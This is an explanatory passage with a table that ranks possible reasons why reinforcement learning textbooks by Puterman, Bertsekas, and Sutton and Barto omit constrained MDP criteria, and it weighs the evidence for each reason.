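The table lists the explanations from most to least supported and compares each with four facts: what Puterman includes, which limits Bertsekas selects, and what each of Sutton and Barto's two editions omits. A dash means the explanation does not apply.

| Explanation | Puterman teaches average limits | Bertsekas teaches mainly per-run limits | Sutton and Barto, 1998 | Sutton and Barto, 2018 |
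| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor fit with the recursion | Explains | Explains | Explains | Explains |
| Separate fields | Explains | Partly | Explains | Partly |
| Stated scope | – | – | Explains | Partly |
| Late learning algorithms | – | No | Explains | Partly |
| Belief in penalties | – | No | Partly | Partly |
| Games as test problems | – | No | No | Partly |

Poor technical fit is the best explanation because it accounts for both what textbooks include and what they leave out. Its main weakness is that it doesn't explain why they omit risk criteria, some of which fit the recursion well. The separation between fields is the second-best explanation, and Sutton and Barto's account of a similar delay supports it. Their stated scope is the most direct evidence of any author's intentions, but it concerns only one book and is so general that it could explain almost any omission.

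The order of the last three explanations is less certain. The late arrival of algorithms ranks above belief in penalties because the dates rule out some possibilities, whereas the evidence about belief is indirect. The explanations also overlap. Researchers who wanted model-free learning that took little compute had a good reason to prefer simple recursions, and a single reward made those recursions possible. If a textbook author clearly explained why they left out CMDPs, the ranking could change for that book.
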